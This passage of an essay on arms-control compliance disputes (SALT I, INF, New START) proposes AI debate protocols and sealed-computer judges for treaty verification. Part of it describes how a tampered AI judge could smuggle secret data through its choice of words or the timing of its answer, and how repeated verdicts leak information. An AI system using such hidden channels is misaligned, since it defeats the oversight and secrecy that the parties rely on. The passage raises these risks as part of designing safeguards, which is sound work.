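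The late dismantling left much less room for argument. The Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union put more missiles on submarines if it scrapped older launchers in exchange. The 1974 procedures gave it four months to scrap each replaced land-based launcher, counted from the start of the new submarine's sea trials, which they defined as the day it first moved under its own power outside its harbour. In early 1976, 41 launchers were overdue. The Soviet Union admitted this before the Americans could raise it, and accepted their demand that no more replacement submarines begin trials until it had caught up.

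The State Department said the Soviets met the new deadline of 1 June, but the columnist Jack Anderson, citing American intelligence, wrote that they finished only in October. Officials told the senators they had no evidence that the Soviets had ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed. When Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether missing the deadline was at least a technical breach, Graybeal agreed that the procedures were legally binding and called this the only clear violation of them that he knew of. The procedures were worded so exactly that Moscow could offer only an excuse, which may be why it admitted missing the deadline.

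### Four disputes about words

The SS-19 dispute went badly because the negotiators had not defined a "heavy" missile in 1972. They had agreed only that a silo's dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The American definition, which the Soviet Union rejected, covered any missile with "a volume significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile in service, and the United States never explained "significantly". Heritage put the volume of the SS-11, the largest light missile, at 69 cubic metres and that of the SS-19 at about 100, some 45 per cent more.

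Even the limit on enlarging silos was unclear. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so making it 15 per cent deeper adds 15 per cent to its volume, making it 15 per cent wider adds 32 per cent, and doing both adds 52 per cent. Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, said the full 15 per cent increase could apply to only one dimension. Kissinger told the National Security Council that the two sides had never fully defined the limit. In any case, the Soviets had fitted the SS-19 mostly by using space that the older missile left empty.

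Kissinger privately judged the missile legal. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, noticed the irony that the United States' own definition barred it from building a missile that large but did not bind the Soviets, who had rejected the definition. The SCC dropped the subject because the SALT II negotiators were already working on it. The negotiators distinguished light missiles from heavy ones by launch weight and throw-weight, which is roughly the weight a missile can carry towards its target. The SS-19 marked the upper limit for light missiles, so the new rule allowed the missile that had caused the complaint.

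The United States had weakened its own case about the SA-5 radar. It feared that the Soviets were turning an air-defence system into a missile defence, and in April 1972 it had stated what it would count as testing "in an ABM mode", exempting radars used for safety or measurement at test ranges. When it complained three years later, the Soviets said that the treaty allowed exactly those uses. Schlesinger thought crews might be switching the radar on whenever something flew past, while Colby said the pattern was too regular for that. The activity stopped soon after the complaint.

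The two sides then clarified the phrase "tested in an ABM mode". The matching *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978) and *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* (1978) confirmed that it did not cover radars built and used only as test instruments, and limited the most powerful of these radars to agreed ranges. A further understanding by the Standing Consultative Commission (1985) barred each side from launching strategic missiles towards an ABM test range while air-defence equipment was operating there. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000) presents this as typical of the treaty's early years, when most American complaints concerned points the treaty left unclear and agreed statements clarified them.

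Nobody disputed that there was a new radar on Kamchatka, but the two sides disagreed over whether Kamchatka had been a "current" test range in 1972. Shortly before the treaty was signed, the Americans had given the Soviets a list of both countries' ranges that omitted Kamchatka. The Soviets neither confirmed nor corrected the list, and said that satellites would prevent any misunderstanding. An older ABM radar on Kamchatka supported their later claim that it had been a current range. The two sides eventually agreed that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, were the only Soviet ABM ranges and that any new one would need consent.

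The concealment cases show how a government's reading of a clause can depend on whose conduct is at issue. The ban covered only "deliberate" concealment that "impedes" monitoring, and it exempted existing construction practices. The United States objected to Soviet canvas and netting, while the Soviet Union objected to the shelters that Americans placed over silos. These shelters had grown from at most 700 square feet to about 2,700, and they stayed in place for ten days to four weeks. Each government said its own covers were permitted. The United States halved the size of its shelters in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979, still insisting that it had never broken the agreement. Both sides could give up a practice without admitting a violation, which would have been harder in a debate with a declared loser.

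### Whether the commission worked

Graybeal told the senators that the SCC had proved effective at resolving compliance questions, and that he knew of no Soviet violation of the two SALT I agreements themselves. Buchheim went further, writing that in every case either the Soviets had stopped what they were doing or new information had removed the American concern. The SS-19 is a counterexample, because the Soviets kept deploying it and no new information removed the American concern about its size.

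Both men were judging their own work, and the government had political reasons to play down violations while it negotiated SALT II. But the secret minutes from 1975 largely match what officials later said in public. In them, Schlesinger said that the SS-19 broke the American statement but not the treaty, and Colby called the SA-5 tests the closest thing they had to a technical violation.

Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, accused Moscow of violating its treaties "repeatedly, flagrantly, and indeed contemptuously". Senator Gordon Humphrey complained that the silo case had taken seven years and ended with Washington "accepting the Soviet position". Everard replies that the United States raised the matter in June 1973, within about six months of detecting additional silos, and that analysts needed time to interpret the evidence. If the Soviet position was true, as the evidence suggests,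 accepting it was also the right outcome.

Heritage made a better argument. It conceded that the Soviets had respected the letter of the Interim Agreement when they built the SS-19, but argued that Washington was wrong to treat this as a legal matter. The Americans had wanted to limit the threat to their silos, and the agreement had failed to do that. This is a serious criticism of the agreement's negotiators and of those who told Congress that it contained safeguards, but a weaker one of the commission, which could not enforce a definition that Moscow had refused to sign. The commission was good at clearing up small misunderstandings and at writing missing rules when both governments wanted them, but it could not make either government accept a rule that would require it to give up a major weapon.

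### When the right answer is "undefined"

Suppose two machines had debated in 1975 whether the Soviet Union was converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The American debater would have cited the volumes of the two missiles and the American definition of "heavy". The Soviet debater would have cited the size of the silos and Moscow's rejection of that definition. Neither would have had to say anything false, so the judge could not have relied on the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The dispute would have narrowed to the meaning of "heavy", which the parties had never agreed on. A judge required to answer yes or no would have had to make the rule itself, and the more persuasive debater would probably have got the rule it wanted.

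A protocol should therefore deal with meaning before facts. Each debater would state how it reads the clause, and the judge would decide whether the governments had agreed on a reading that covers the case. If they had, the debate could move on to the facts. Otherwise, the judge would answer "undefined" and return the clause to the governments. "Undefined" would mean that better evidence could not have settled the matter, whereas "not shown" would mean that the accuser's evidence was too weak.

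An accused state would be tempted to call every inconvenient word undefined. To prevent this, the protocol could require the state's debater to offer a rival reading, support it from the text or the negotiating record, and show that that reading would change the verdict. The Soviets could have met this test on "heavy" but not on the 41 launchers, because no sensible reading of "four months" would have helped them.

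Vague treaty language can also be useful, and an answer of "undefined" could make it less so. Graybeal thought that an exact limit on testing "in an ABM mode" would have encouraged the Soviets to design around it, while general wording left the Americans free to challenge anything suspicious. The challenge over the SA-5 radar seems to have worked, but Moscow might have continued the tests if a judge had announced that the phrase was undefined. The protocol should at least say that "undefined" does not mean the conduct is permitted. It could also require the accused state to pause the disputed activity while the governments negotiate, although a state is far more likely to pause radar tests than the deployment of a new missile.

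Negotiators would do better to find the gaps before a treaty enters into force. Debaters could help by inventing borderline cases for them, such as a missile of 100 cubic metres in an unchanged silo. The two sides would not always agree on a definition as a result. Graybeal believed that the Soviets refused the American definition in 1972 because they already knew how big their next missile would be. But if debaters had raised this case, the American side would have had to tell Congress plainly that the treaty did not cover such a missile.

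### What to do with a one-sided interpretation

The American statement on heavy missiles should have counted for little in such a debate. It showed what the United States wanted, and the Soviet reply showed that the two sides had not agreed. A judge could use the statement as evidence that the term was undefined, but could not hold the Soviet Union to it.

A statement that the other side leaves unanswered is harder to handle. Glenn said that testimony to the Senate had taken Soviet silence to mean that Moscow did not disagree. Graybeal warned against this, because silence leaves the other side free to do as it likes later. The judge could still hold a government to its own words. The United States had exempted range instruments in 1972, so it was in a poor position to complain about a radar that really was one. A sensible rule would be that a one-sided statement limits what its author can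 claim but does not bind the other party.

The Americans did better when they asked for an answer. In an exchange reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the American delegation said that the treaty's ban on mobile ABM systems ruled out launchers and radars that "were not permanent fixed types", and asked whether Moscow agreed. In April 1972 the Soviet delegation replied that there was a general common understanding. A judge could rely on the agreed reading as if it were part of the treaty.

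Agreed, rejected and unanswered statements can look alike on paper, so a debater might present a rejected statement as a rule. A judge that sees only the passages the debaters quote could also be misled about what silence meant, as senators could. Both governments should therefore label each document in advance as one of the three.

Even an agreed reading can fail to cover a case. During the 1970s the Soviets developed an ABM radar that crews could put up in months instead of years. The State Department concluded that it was not mobile, because nobody could readily move or hide it. But the reading Moscow had confirmed was about whether a radar was of a permanent fixed type, and a radar can be hard to move without being permanent. A judge might have to answer "undefined" in such a case too, even though the two sides had done almost everything right.

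## Showing evidence without revealing its source: the INF missile dispute

A government that accuses another of secretly cheating often relies on secret sources, and it may permanently lose them if it shows evidence that would convince others. If it produces an intercepted radio signal, the accused can encrypt the next one. If it produces a document, the accused can look for whoever had access to it. Even the time and place of a missile test can help the accused work out which satellites and radars could have observed it. The United States complained about the SA-5 radar in 1975 without exposing its sources, but in the dispute that ended the INF Treaty, over a Russian missile, it never found a way to make a convincing case without exposing them.

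### Two kinds of test

The INF Treaty's 500-kilometre limit applied only to ground-launched missiles. The treaty let a party test longer-range sea-launched and air-launched missiles on land, as long as the launcher was fixed in place, was used only for tests and could be distinguished from launchers for ground-launched missiles.

In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a statement to reporters in November 2018, Coats accused Russia of abusing this exception. Russia had probably begun secret work on the 9M729 cruise missile by the mid-2000s. It first fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. By 2015 it had finished testing a missile that could fly a banned distance and be launched from a vehicle. Both sets of tests took place at the Kapustin Yar test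 range, according to the US State Department's *2020 Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2020).

Neither kind of test looked illegal by itself. The long flights could have been tests of a naval missile, and the short ones stayed within the limit. The charge depended on showing that both launchers had fired the same missile, which no single photograph or flight record could do. The Diplomat (2018) suggested that this partly explained why the Obama administration had not released "smoking gun" evidence earlier.

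It may also explain why Washington did not raise the tests, which began in 2008, with Moscow until May 2013. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Congress that analysts had at first been unable to rule out a naval or air-launched missile. Two senators suspected that the administration had kept quiet to protect the New START treaty while the Senate debated it. Both explanations could be true.

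### What Washington disclosed

The American case came out in pieces over seven years.

| Date | Audience | What Washington disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2011 | Congress | Concern about the tests |
| May 2013 | Russia | A first complaint |
| January 2014 | NATO allies | The same concern |
| July 2014 | The public | A finding that Russia had broken the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, which Washington did not name |
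| By April 2017 | Russia | The designation of the launcher's chassis, the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests |
| November 2017 | The public | The missile's name |
| November 2018 | The public | The two kinds of test |

Outside experts had so little information that they suspected several other weapons, including the R-500, a cruise missile with a shorter range, and the RS-26, a ballistic missile. The United States eventually said it meant neither.

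The treaty's commission, the SVC, played a small part. It had not met since 2000 when the United States called a meeting in October 2016, more than three years after its first complaint. The delegations met that November without progress. Russia began deploying the missile the next month, according to American press reports. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reported that Christopher Ford, a National Security Council official, publicly named the missile on 29 November 2017. The commission met once more two weeks later.

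President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, about a month before Coats publicly explained how Russia had broken it. In December Washington gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, and on 2 February 2019 it gave formal notice of withdrawal. The White House (2019) justified the withdrawal by citing nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings. The treaty ended on 2 August.

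### Russia's reply

Russia denied the charge throughout, but its denials became more specific. According to the State Department, Moscow pretended until November 2017 not to know which missile the Americans meant, then said that the 9M729 existed but could not reach a banned range. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, later said that Russia had never denied the missile's existence, Interfax reported in *Russia stayed committed to INF Treaty, never tested 9M729 on forbidden range*. He also said that the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test in September 2017.

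The treaty defined a new cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before its fuel ran out. A short flight is weak evidence of that range because a crew can program the missile to stop early. The Congressional Research Service notes that one flight would probably not be enough to estimate the maximum, and that analysts would also need to consider the missile's fuel and weight. Short flights therefore could not prove that Russia had complied, however many there were, although one long flight of the same missile could prove a violation.

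In January 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the missile and demonstrate its limited range if the Americans would do something similar for their launchers in Romania. The United States refused, saying that inspecting a missile could not confirm its range and that Russia had to destroy the whole system. The claim about inspection was too dismissive, because a look at the fuel tank and engine would have helped analysts estimate the range, although Russia could have prepared a special missile for the occasion. Eight days later, Russia displayed a launcher and a canister to foreign military attachés and reporters, but no missile. American and NATO officials stayed away.

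Russia made three counter-charges. One concerned the Mk-41 launchers in Romania, which hold missile-defence interceptors, because the US Navy fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from Mk-41s on its ships. The United States answered that the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire a Tomahawk. Russia also objected to the target missiles that the United States used in missile-defence tests, one of which flew about 1,000 kilometres. The United States replied that the targets had never carried weapons and that the treaty allowed the use of old rocket stages for research. Finally, Russia argued that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, and the United States answered that drones, unlike cruise missiles, return and land.

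Some of Russia's complaints predate the American charge. Podvig and Woolf trace the ones about targets and drones back to 2000 and 2001. Those two were mostly about the treaty's wording, so a judge could have decided them without secret evidence. The Mk-41 complaint was harder to decide because Russia could not see the software. In that dispute, the United States was the accused party and was asking to be believed.

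### Had Russia been told enough?

Podvig and Woolf conclude that the two governments never agreed on the facts. They blame the piecemeal disclosures and the long delay in using the SVC. They add that the Obama administration apparently wanted Russia to admit the violation before it would engage further, while Russia said it did not know exactly what it was supposed to admit.

The State Department insists that it gave Russia "more than enough information" to discuss the matter properly, and the evidence supports it on one point. Podvig and Woolf themselves think it virtually certain that Russia could identify the missile, and with the coordinates of the tests Russia could have checked its own records. According to The Herald's *US provides no objective data on Russia's alleged breach of INF Treaty*, Ryabkov was still complaining in November 2018 that Russia could not investigate until Washington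 named the missile and the specific launches. By then the United States had publicly named the missile and, by its own account, told Russia where the tests took place.

But information that lets the accused identify its own conduct may not be enough to persuade anyone else. As Podvig and Woolf understand it, Russia argued that the missile in the long flights was not the 9M729. Russian officials needed no more details to know if this was a lie, but if it was true, they needed to see why American analysts thought otherwise. Any outsider trying to decide between the two accounts needed to see this too. Washington never released that evidence to Russia or the public.

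Each government also treated the other's questions as spying. Coats said that Russia kept asking for details to learn how the United States had detected the violation. The War Zone's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018) reported that Russia accused the Americans of fabricating the charge to learn about its missiles. Even an honest question could have drawn out such information, so governments acting in good faith would also have had reason to hold back.

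### A judge in a sealed computer

An AI judge might be able to read evidence that neither government would show the other. Scher and Thiergart describe a suitable tool, called a trusted execution environment, which is a protected part of a computer that runs only software both sides have approved and hides the data from both of them. They propose it for testing AI models. In a treaty dispute it could work like this:

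1. The governments agree on the software for the judge and the debaters, and on a list of permitted answers. Each computes the software's fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. Technicians load the software onto a computer in a building that both sides guard. The chip signs a statement containing the fingerprint of the software it is running, and both governments check it.
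3. Each government encrypts its evidence so that only the protected part of the computer can read it.
4. The debaters read all the evidence and argue before the judge. None of the exchange leaves the computer.
5. The computer releases one answer from the list.
6. Both governments watch as technicians destroy the computer's memory.

In the 9M729 case, the United States could have submitted its evidence that the two launchers had fired the same missile. Russia could have submitted drawings of the missile's fuel tank and engine, and would have had good reason to if it was innocent. The United States could also have submitted the Mk-41 software to answer Russia's counter-charge.

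Russia's debater would have to read the American secrets, because it could not rebut evidence it had never seen. Moscow could therefore have no contact with its debater after the debater had read them. Similarly, in some British national security cases, a special advocate represents a person's interests but normally may not consult that person after seeing the secret material. A sealed debater would have only the files it came with and could not ask the ministry for another in response to an unexpected claim, as a diplomat can. A government would have to guess in advance what its debater might need, or hand over almost everything.

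### Trusting the computer

Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure against well-resourced states. A chip signs its statements with a secret key. A state that extracted the key could fake the signature and run different software that copied the other side's evidence. One remedy they discuss is an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering, but this still needs development. They call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

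The origin of the chips would matter too. Scher and Thiergart's example of this technology comes from Nvidia, an American company, and Russia could reasonably fear a hidden weakness in an American chip. The governments could buy a large batch and let each side take apart a random sample. This would work well for finding a part added to a few chips, but it might miss a flaw in the design of all of them. The governments could also use older, simpler chips, which are easier to examine but would make the judge slower or less capable.

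Nobody can fully prove that the secrets have been deleted. Both sides can watch a machine go into a shredder, but a copy could have left it earlier. They would have to rely on the computer having been isolated during the debate, with no network connection and a single channel for the answer. Destroying everything also rules out an appeal, because nobody could check how the judge reached its decision. The governments could instead keep an encrypted record that opens only with a key from each of them, but then the secrets would still exist.

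### What a verdict gives away

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. If the judge can also answer "not shown" or "undefined", the four possible answers carry at most two bits. Even an answer this short can reveal a valuable secret. If Russia had cheated, it would learn from a guilty verdict that the Americans could prove it, and if it had thought the tests were well hidden, it would start looking for the leak.

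The danger grows with each question the judge answers. Suppose a state wants to know at which of the day's 1,440 minutes a rival's satellite comes into view. If the state can stage suspicious activity at times it chooses and get a verdict on each, every answer can halve the possibilities, and ten answers will narrow the time to about a minute and a half. Regular, scheduled debates would make this easier, which is another reason to limit how many questions the judge answers.

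Reasons reveal far more than verdicts. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so an explanation of 100 words might carry 500 bits. That is enough for a judge that somebody had tampered with to hide the coordinates of ten places, to within about ten metres, in its choice of words. The judge could instead choose from 16 reasons that both governments had approved beforehand, which would add at most four bits. One of them might be "both launchers fired the same type of missile". Even that would show Russia which part of the American case was strong. The computer should also release its answer at a fixed time, since a judge could otherwise send a signal by answering early or late.

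### Forged and selected evidence

Sealing the computer keeps the evidence secret but doesn't ensure that it is genuine. A debater can attack a clumsy forgery by pointing out, for example, that a shadow falls the wrong way, but a consistent forgery has no such errors to point out. A digital signature on a satellite image would not help much, because the accuser owns the satellite and controls the key that signs its images.

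Leaving out evidence may be a greater danger than forgery, because the accuser doesn't have to fake anything. American analysts had observed a series of tests over several years. If some of their data had suggested two different missiles, the American debater could have omitted that data. To make this harder, each government could deposit a fingerprint of its sensor data every day. Any later change to a record would then be detectable, and a missing day would be obvious. This would not catch data that a government forged before depositing the fingerprint or never entered in the record, and it would work only if governments started years before they needed it.

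Unlike the SVC, a sealed judge could compare the American record of a flight with Russia's own test data, which the Americans had never seen. An American forger would have had to guess details in the Russian files, so a close match would be strong evidence that both records were genuine. If the records disagreed, at least one would be wrong, but argument alone might not show which. Russia could also refuse to submit its files, in which case a duty like the one in managed access would require it to answer in some other way.

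Physical evidence turned up later, in the war in Ukraine. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cited a Ukrainian official who said Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025. A military source said one of the missiles had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Photographs of the debris showed parts marked "9M729", and the missile expert Jeffrey Lewis judged that the engine and other pieces were consistent with that missile. In February 2026 The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters report on ten more images from Ukrainian law enforcement sources. Reuters could not verify where or when those images were taken.

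The number stamped on the metal would be easy to fake, and Ukraine has an obvious interest in the story, but a convincing engine would be much harder to fake. If the reported flight distance is right, Russia's stated range of 480 kilometres is very hard to believe. The debris still does not quite prove that Russia broke the treaty, because Russia was free to extend the missile's range after the treaty ended in August 2019.

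### If the loser rejects the verdict

The NATO allies that had seen the American evidence could state a conclusion without publishing their grounds for it. In July 2018 the alliance called a Russian violation "the most plausible assessment", and by December its foreign ministers had concluded that the missile broke the treaty. Russia rejected this too. Later that month it put its own resolution on the treaty to the UN General Assembly, where 43 countries voted for it, 46 against and 78 abstained. The American case, which rested on secret evidence, had united NATO without winning over most governments, though some may have abstained for reasons unrelated to the missile.

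A judge that both states had inspected and accepted would be harder to dismiss than the accuser's allies. The loser could still say that the other side had given it forged evidence, and the winner could not rebut this without revealing the evidence.

A sealed verdict might therefore do more good if it led to an open test. After reading the secret evidence, the judge could name a deployed Russian battalion and require it to show one of its missiles to inspectors, who would measure the fuel tank. Russia would learn which unit the judge had picked but not why, and everyone could see either the measurements or Russia's refusal. The INF Treaty provided for no such test by the time of this dispute, because its inspections had ended in 2001.

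## Keeping both parties in the argument when relations worsen

A sealed computer protects two governments' secrets only while both agree to keep it running. The bilateral commissions also depended on consent from both sides. Either government could publish what the other had told it, respond to an accusation with one of its own, or stop attending, and between them Washington and Moscow have done all three. Whoever writes a debate protocol has to decide what stays private, how to handle counter-accusations, and what happens when one side leaves.

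### The privacy rule

The SCC's regulations required it to meet in private and barred it from publishing its proceedings without "the express consent of both Commissioners". Reporters learned little more than when and where it met.

Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1979 that the commission's privacy rule had made its exchanges fairly candid, and he gave the rule much of the credit for the commission's results. He admitted that it also went against the American preference for open diplomacy and that he had no complete answer for anyone who objected. His partial answer was that diplomats normally negotiate in private and that the administration told the relevant committees of Congress about any understanding it reached. Graybeal added that privacy let a government ask about an ambiguous activity without outsiders immediately concluding that the treaty was failing.

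The committee's chairman took the rule to mean that Moscow could keep the proceedings secret. Graybeal corrected him, saying the negotiating record left no doubt that neither commissioner had a veto over the American government, which could publish the results or even the proceedings if it thought this served the country.

The rule therefore restrained the commissioners but not the people who instructed them. Early in 1975, just before the session at which the United States first raised compliance questions, American publications ran articles about the supposed violations, and the Soviets complained. They complained again in March 1978, after Washington published its own paper on compliance. The commissioners kept working after both episodes, finishing two more protocols by the end of 1976 and clarifying the rule on ABM testing in 1978.

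A leaked debate transcript would do more damage than a leaked meeting summary, because it would contain every concession word for word. If the debate runs inside a sealed computer, the governments can leak only the verdict, but the winner will badly want to publish it. Graybeal wanted discussions kept private while an issue was open, and wanted the parties to decide afresh afterwards whether to release the result. With a machine judge, the parties should decide this before the first charge, when neither knows who will win.

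### The SCC under Reagan

The commission's output fell before Ronald Reagan took office. In spring 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the Senate's failure to approve SALT II, the delegations suspended work on procedures for carrying out that treaty, according to Everard in *Arms Control Discourse*. The new administration then could not decide whether to keep observing the SALT agreements or using the commission. It postponed the March 1981 session until late May, and decided to do so only just before the session was due to begin.

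In 1979 Buchheim warned that the Soviets cared a great deal about Americans not "forever going around the world calling them liars and cheats". Pringle's *Reagan's accusations could destroy S.A.L.T. Treaty* reprinted the remark in April 1983. By then Reagan had said, at his first press conference as president, that the Soviets reserved the right "to lie, to cheat", according to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*. In September 1982 the American delegation accused the Soviet Union of secretly deploying the SS-16 missile. The Soviets denied it and added that SALT II did not cover the missile anyway, and the session adjourned until December. According to Everard, the SCC signed no agreements in Reagan's first term.

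In January 1984, the Reagan administration began publicly reporting Soviet violations to Congress. The first report covered seven issues, and the next, in February 1985, added six. An advisory committee that Reagan had appointed went further in a report whose summary came out in October 1984. The committee revived the complaint about the SS-19 missile, although the State Department had reported in 1979 that the missile's size was not a violation. It also blamed the failure to restore compliance on "near total reliance on secret diplomacy". Nine of the committee's 12 members sat on the board of the Committee on the Present Danger, which had campaigned against SALT II.

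Everard's best evidence that the public reports were unfair concerns air-defence radars. In 1985 the SCC agreed to restrict their use during ABM tests, but that December's report charged the Soviets with a probable violation over such radars without mentioning the agreement. The administration could have replied that a rule for future tests did not excuse earlier ones, but the report still left readers with the impression that the commission had achieved nothing.

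The dispute over the SS-25, a mobile Soviet missile, shows how argument moved out of the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC). SALT II allowed each side one new type of missile, and the Soviets had already used their allowance. They called the SS-25 a modified SS-13, which the treaty permitted if the two missiles' throw-weights differed by no more than five per cent. The Americans put the difference at around 90 per cent. The Soviets replied that the Americans had left some of the SS-13's equipment out of the calculation. The SCC had handled similar questions in the 1970s. But in October 1985, the month a new session opened, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger announced an "unquestionable violation", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. A Soviet official explained his side's calculation at a press conference the following June. Inside the commission, according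 to Everard, the Americans only demanded an end to the programme and the Soviets supplied no weights.

The American government was also divided. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) reproduces the paper that officials prepared for that October session, under a covering memo that calls the executive branch "once again highly fractured". The agencies disagreed about whether to raise seven of the 16 matters on their list and how to raise two more, but they had agreed on a reply to each of the six Soviet complaints.

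In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the Interim Agreement and SALT II. *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission* (Graybeal and Krepon, 1988) argues that disputes left unresolved in the SCC contributed to this decision. The Soviets asked for a special SCC session, which met in July. The Americans promised not to deploy more missile warheads than the Soviet Union and invited it to join them in "mutual restraint", but the Soviets declined.

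That September the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 243* (1986) reorganised the American side. Every participating agency got a representative on the delegation, which the National Security Council was to guide, but the agencies' disagreements remained unsettled. Everard quotes an earlier observation by Graybeal and Krepon that when the agencies cannot agree on a proposal, the commissioner is not free to make one. An AI debater representing a divided government would have the same problem, because the government could not tell it which charge to argue.

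### Did publicity ruin the commission?

Former members of the commission told Pringle that confidentiality had been essential to its success. William Jackson, a former arms-control adviser, said the administration seemed "more interested in trashing SALT than preserving it", since it had taken its charges to the newspapers instead of to Geneva. Critics of arms control thought the commission had been part of the problem all along. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* listed faith in the commission among the assumptions that had let governments accept weak verification. On this view, officials signed rules they could not check, then raised the resulting doubts confidentially in the commission, where nobody had to act on them.

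Publicity probably doesn't explain the whole decline, which began in 1980, about four years before the first public report. The commission also kept meeting after the Soviets walked out of the main nuclear negotiations in late 1983, and it reached the radar agreement even after the public reports had begun.

Publicity got no better results than secrecy. In the White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, from early 1987, Reagan wrote that the Soviets had still not corrected their violations. According to the directive, the public reports were meant to build support for American responses and for stricter verification in future treaties, as well as to put pressure on Moscow. A charge can build that support even if the accused never answers it, so a government with those aims has little use for a forum in which it might have to accept an explanation.

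The commission probably declined mainly because neither government much wanted what it could provide. Publicity probably made this worse by making it politically harder to accept the other side's account. A debate protocol can at least reduce that difficulty. Directive 260 confined the public report to issues that the United States had already raised with Moscow, and a protocol could copy this rule so that no government first learns of a charge from a newspaper.

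### Why a counter-charge pays

In the 1970s the commission divided its time about equally between the two sides' complaints, which Buchheim attributed to Moscow's wish not to be the only one on the defensive. Counter-charges are even more useful when the parties trade issues against each other, because each charge is something a party can offer to drop.

The October 1985 paper shows a Soviet complaint becoming something the Americans might make concessions to settle. The Soviets had proposed an additional way of dismantling missile tubes on submarines. The State Department wanted to bargain over it and obtain rules for bombers that might force the Soviets to scrap up to 30 aircraft, which Moscow said were now tankers. The package drawn up for this option would also have settled the Soviet complaint about how the United States was dismantling its Titan II launchers, by making Moscow accept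 the method. The Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the Soviet Union already had to scrap any excess bombers and should get nothing for doing so. Moscow offered a similar trade that autumn, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Weinberger Uses Photos, Charts to Tell NATO That Soviets Violate Arms Pacts*. It would stop building its radar near Krasnoyarsk if the United States gave up modernising two of its own, in England and Greenland.

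A state that has committed one serious violation has good reason to collect small grievances against the other side, because it can offer to drop them in exchange for silence about the violation. Graybeal told senators in 1979 that linking issues in this way was a mistake and that each should be resolved on its merits.

A machine debate could enforce this advice better than a commission could. Each charge would have its own question, fixed before the argument starts, and its own evidence, debate and verdict. If the question is whether state B has more than 100 interceptors, B's debater gains nothing by accusing A of having an illegal radar. B could bring that charge separately, using part of its quota, and if the charge was weak, it would lead to a weak verdict instead of a concession.

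Two kinds of case need an exception. In the first, both charges involve the same clause, as when each side complained in the 1970s about the covers over the other's missile silos. The judge should keep the facts apart but read the clause the same way for both charges. In the second, one side cites the other's breach as its defence, because international law sometimes lets a state withhold what it owes in response to another state's breach. If A stops sending data and says that B stopped first, the judge would have to decide the charge against B before the charge against A.

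With separate dockets, the governments could still trade when they negotiate a settlement, though each would know by then how strong its charges were. Separate dockets could also drive away a government that was the accused in every debate. Giving both sides the same number of hearings, whether or not they use them all, would preserve some of the balance that the Soviets wanted.

### New START and the empty chair

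New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and to 800 launchers and heavy bombers. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise. The longest-running argument concerned American conversions. In February 2018 Russia's foreign ministry complained that it could not confirm that the United States had taken 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers out of nuclear use. Counting them would have put the United States well over the limit of 800. The United States said its conversions met the treaty's requirements. The two sides had not settled the matter when they extended the treaty for five years in 2021, so the open dispute did not by itself make either side leave.

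Events outside the treaty caused the break. The two governments had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States asked to resume them in summer 2022, Russia said that health rules still prevented them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the State Department thought the real reason was anger over the measures Western countries took against Russia after it invaded Ukraine. Russia agreed to a BCC session that November, then backed out. In January 2023 the United States for the first time accused Russia of violating the treaty.

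On 28 February 2023 Russia notified the United States that it was suspending New START, and it stopped sending data the same day. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* describes what followed. In March the United States proposed an emergency session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC), which Russia promptly refused. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding its own data. In 2024 the two countries held no sessions or inspections, and Russia provided no data. That December Russia repeated that it would keep to the treaty's limits, but it would not discuss American doubts about whether it had done so.

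The State Department found that in 2024 Russia had broken its New START obligations to attend meetings, admit inspectors and report on its forces. It was confident that Russia had not gone far over the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, but thought Russia might have exceeded it slightly for part of the year. The treaty allowed inspectors to choose a missile at a Russian base and count its warheads, for up to ten missiles a year. Satellites could not replace those counts. When Russia stopped taking part, it ended the discussions and also removed the evidence that would have settled the question of its warhead numbers.

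New START expired in February 2026, ending the obligation to hold sessions of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, exchange data and admit inspectors. Each side can still monitor the other with its own satellites. A 1988 agreement on giving notice of missile launches does not depend on New START, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to observe that agreement. But the 1988 agreement provides no forum for disputes about the number of warheads on a missile.

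### A new channel for AI incidents

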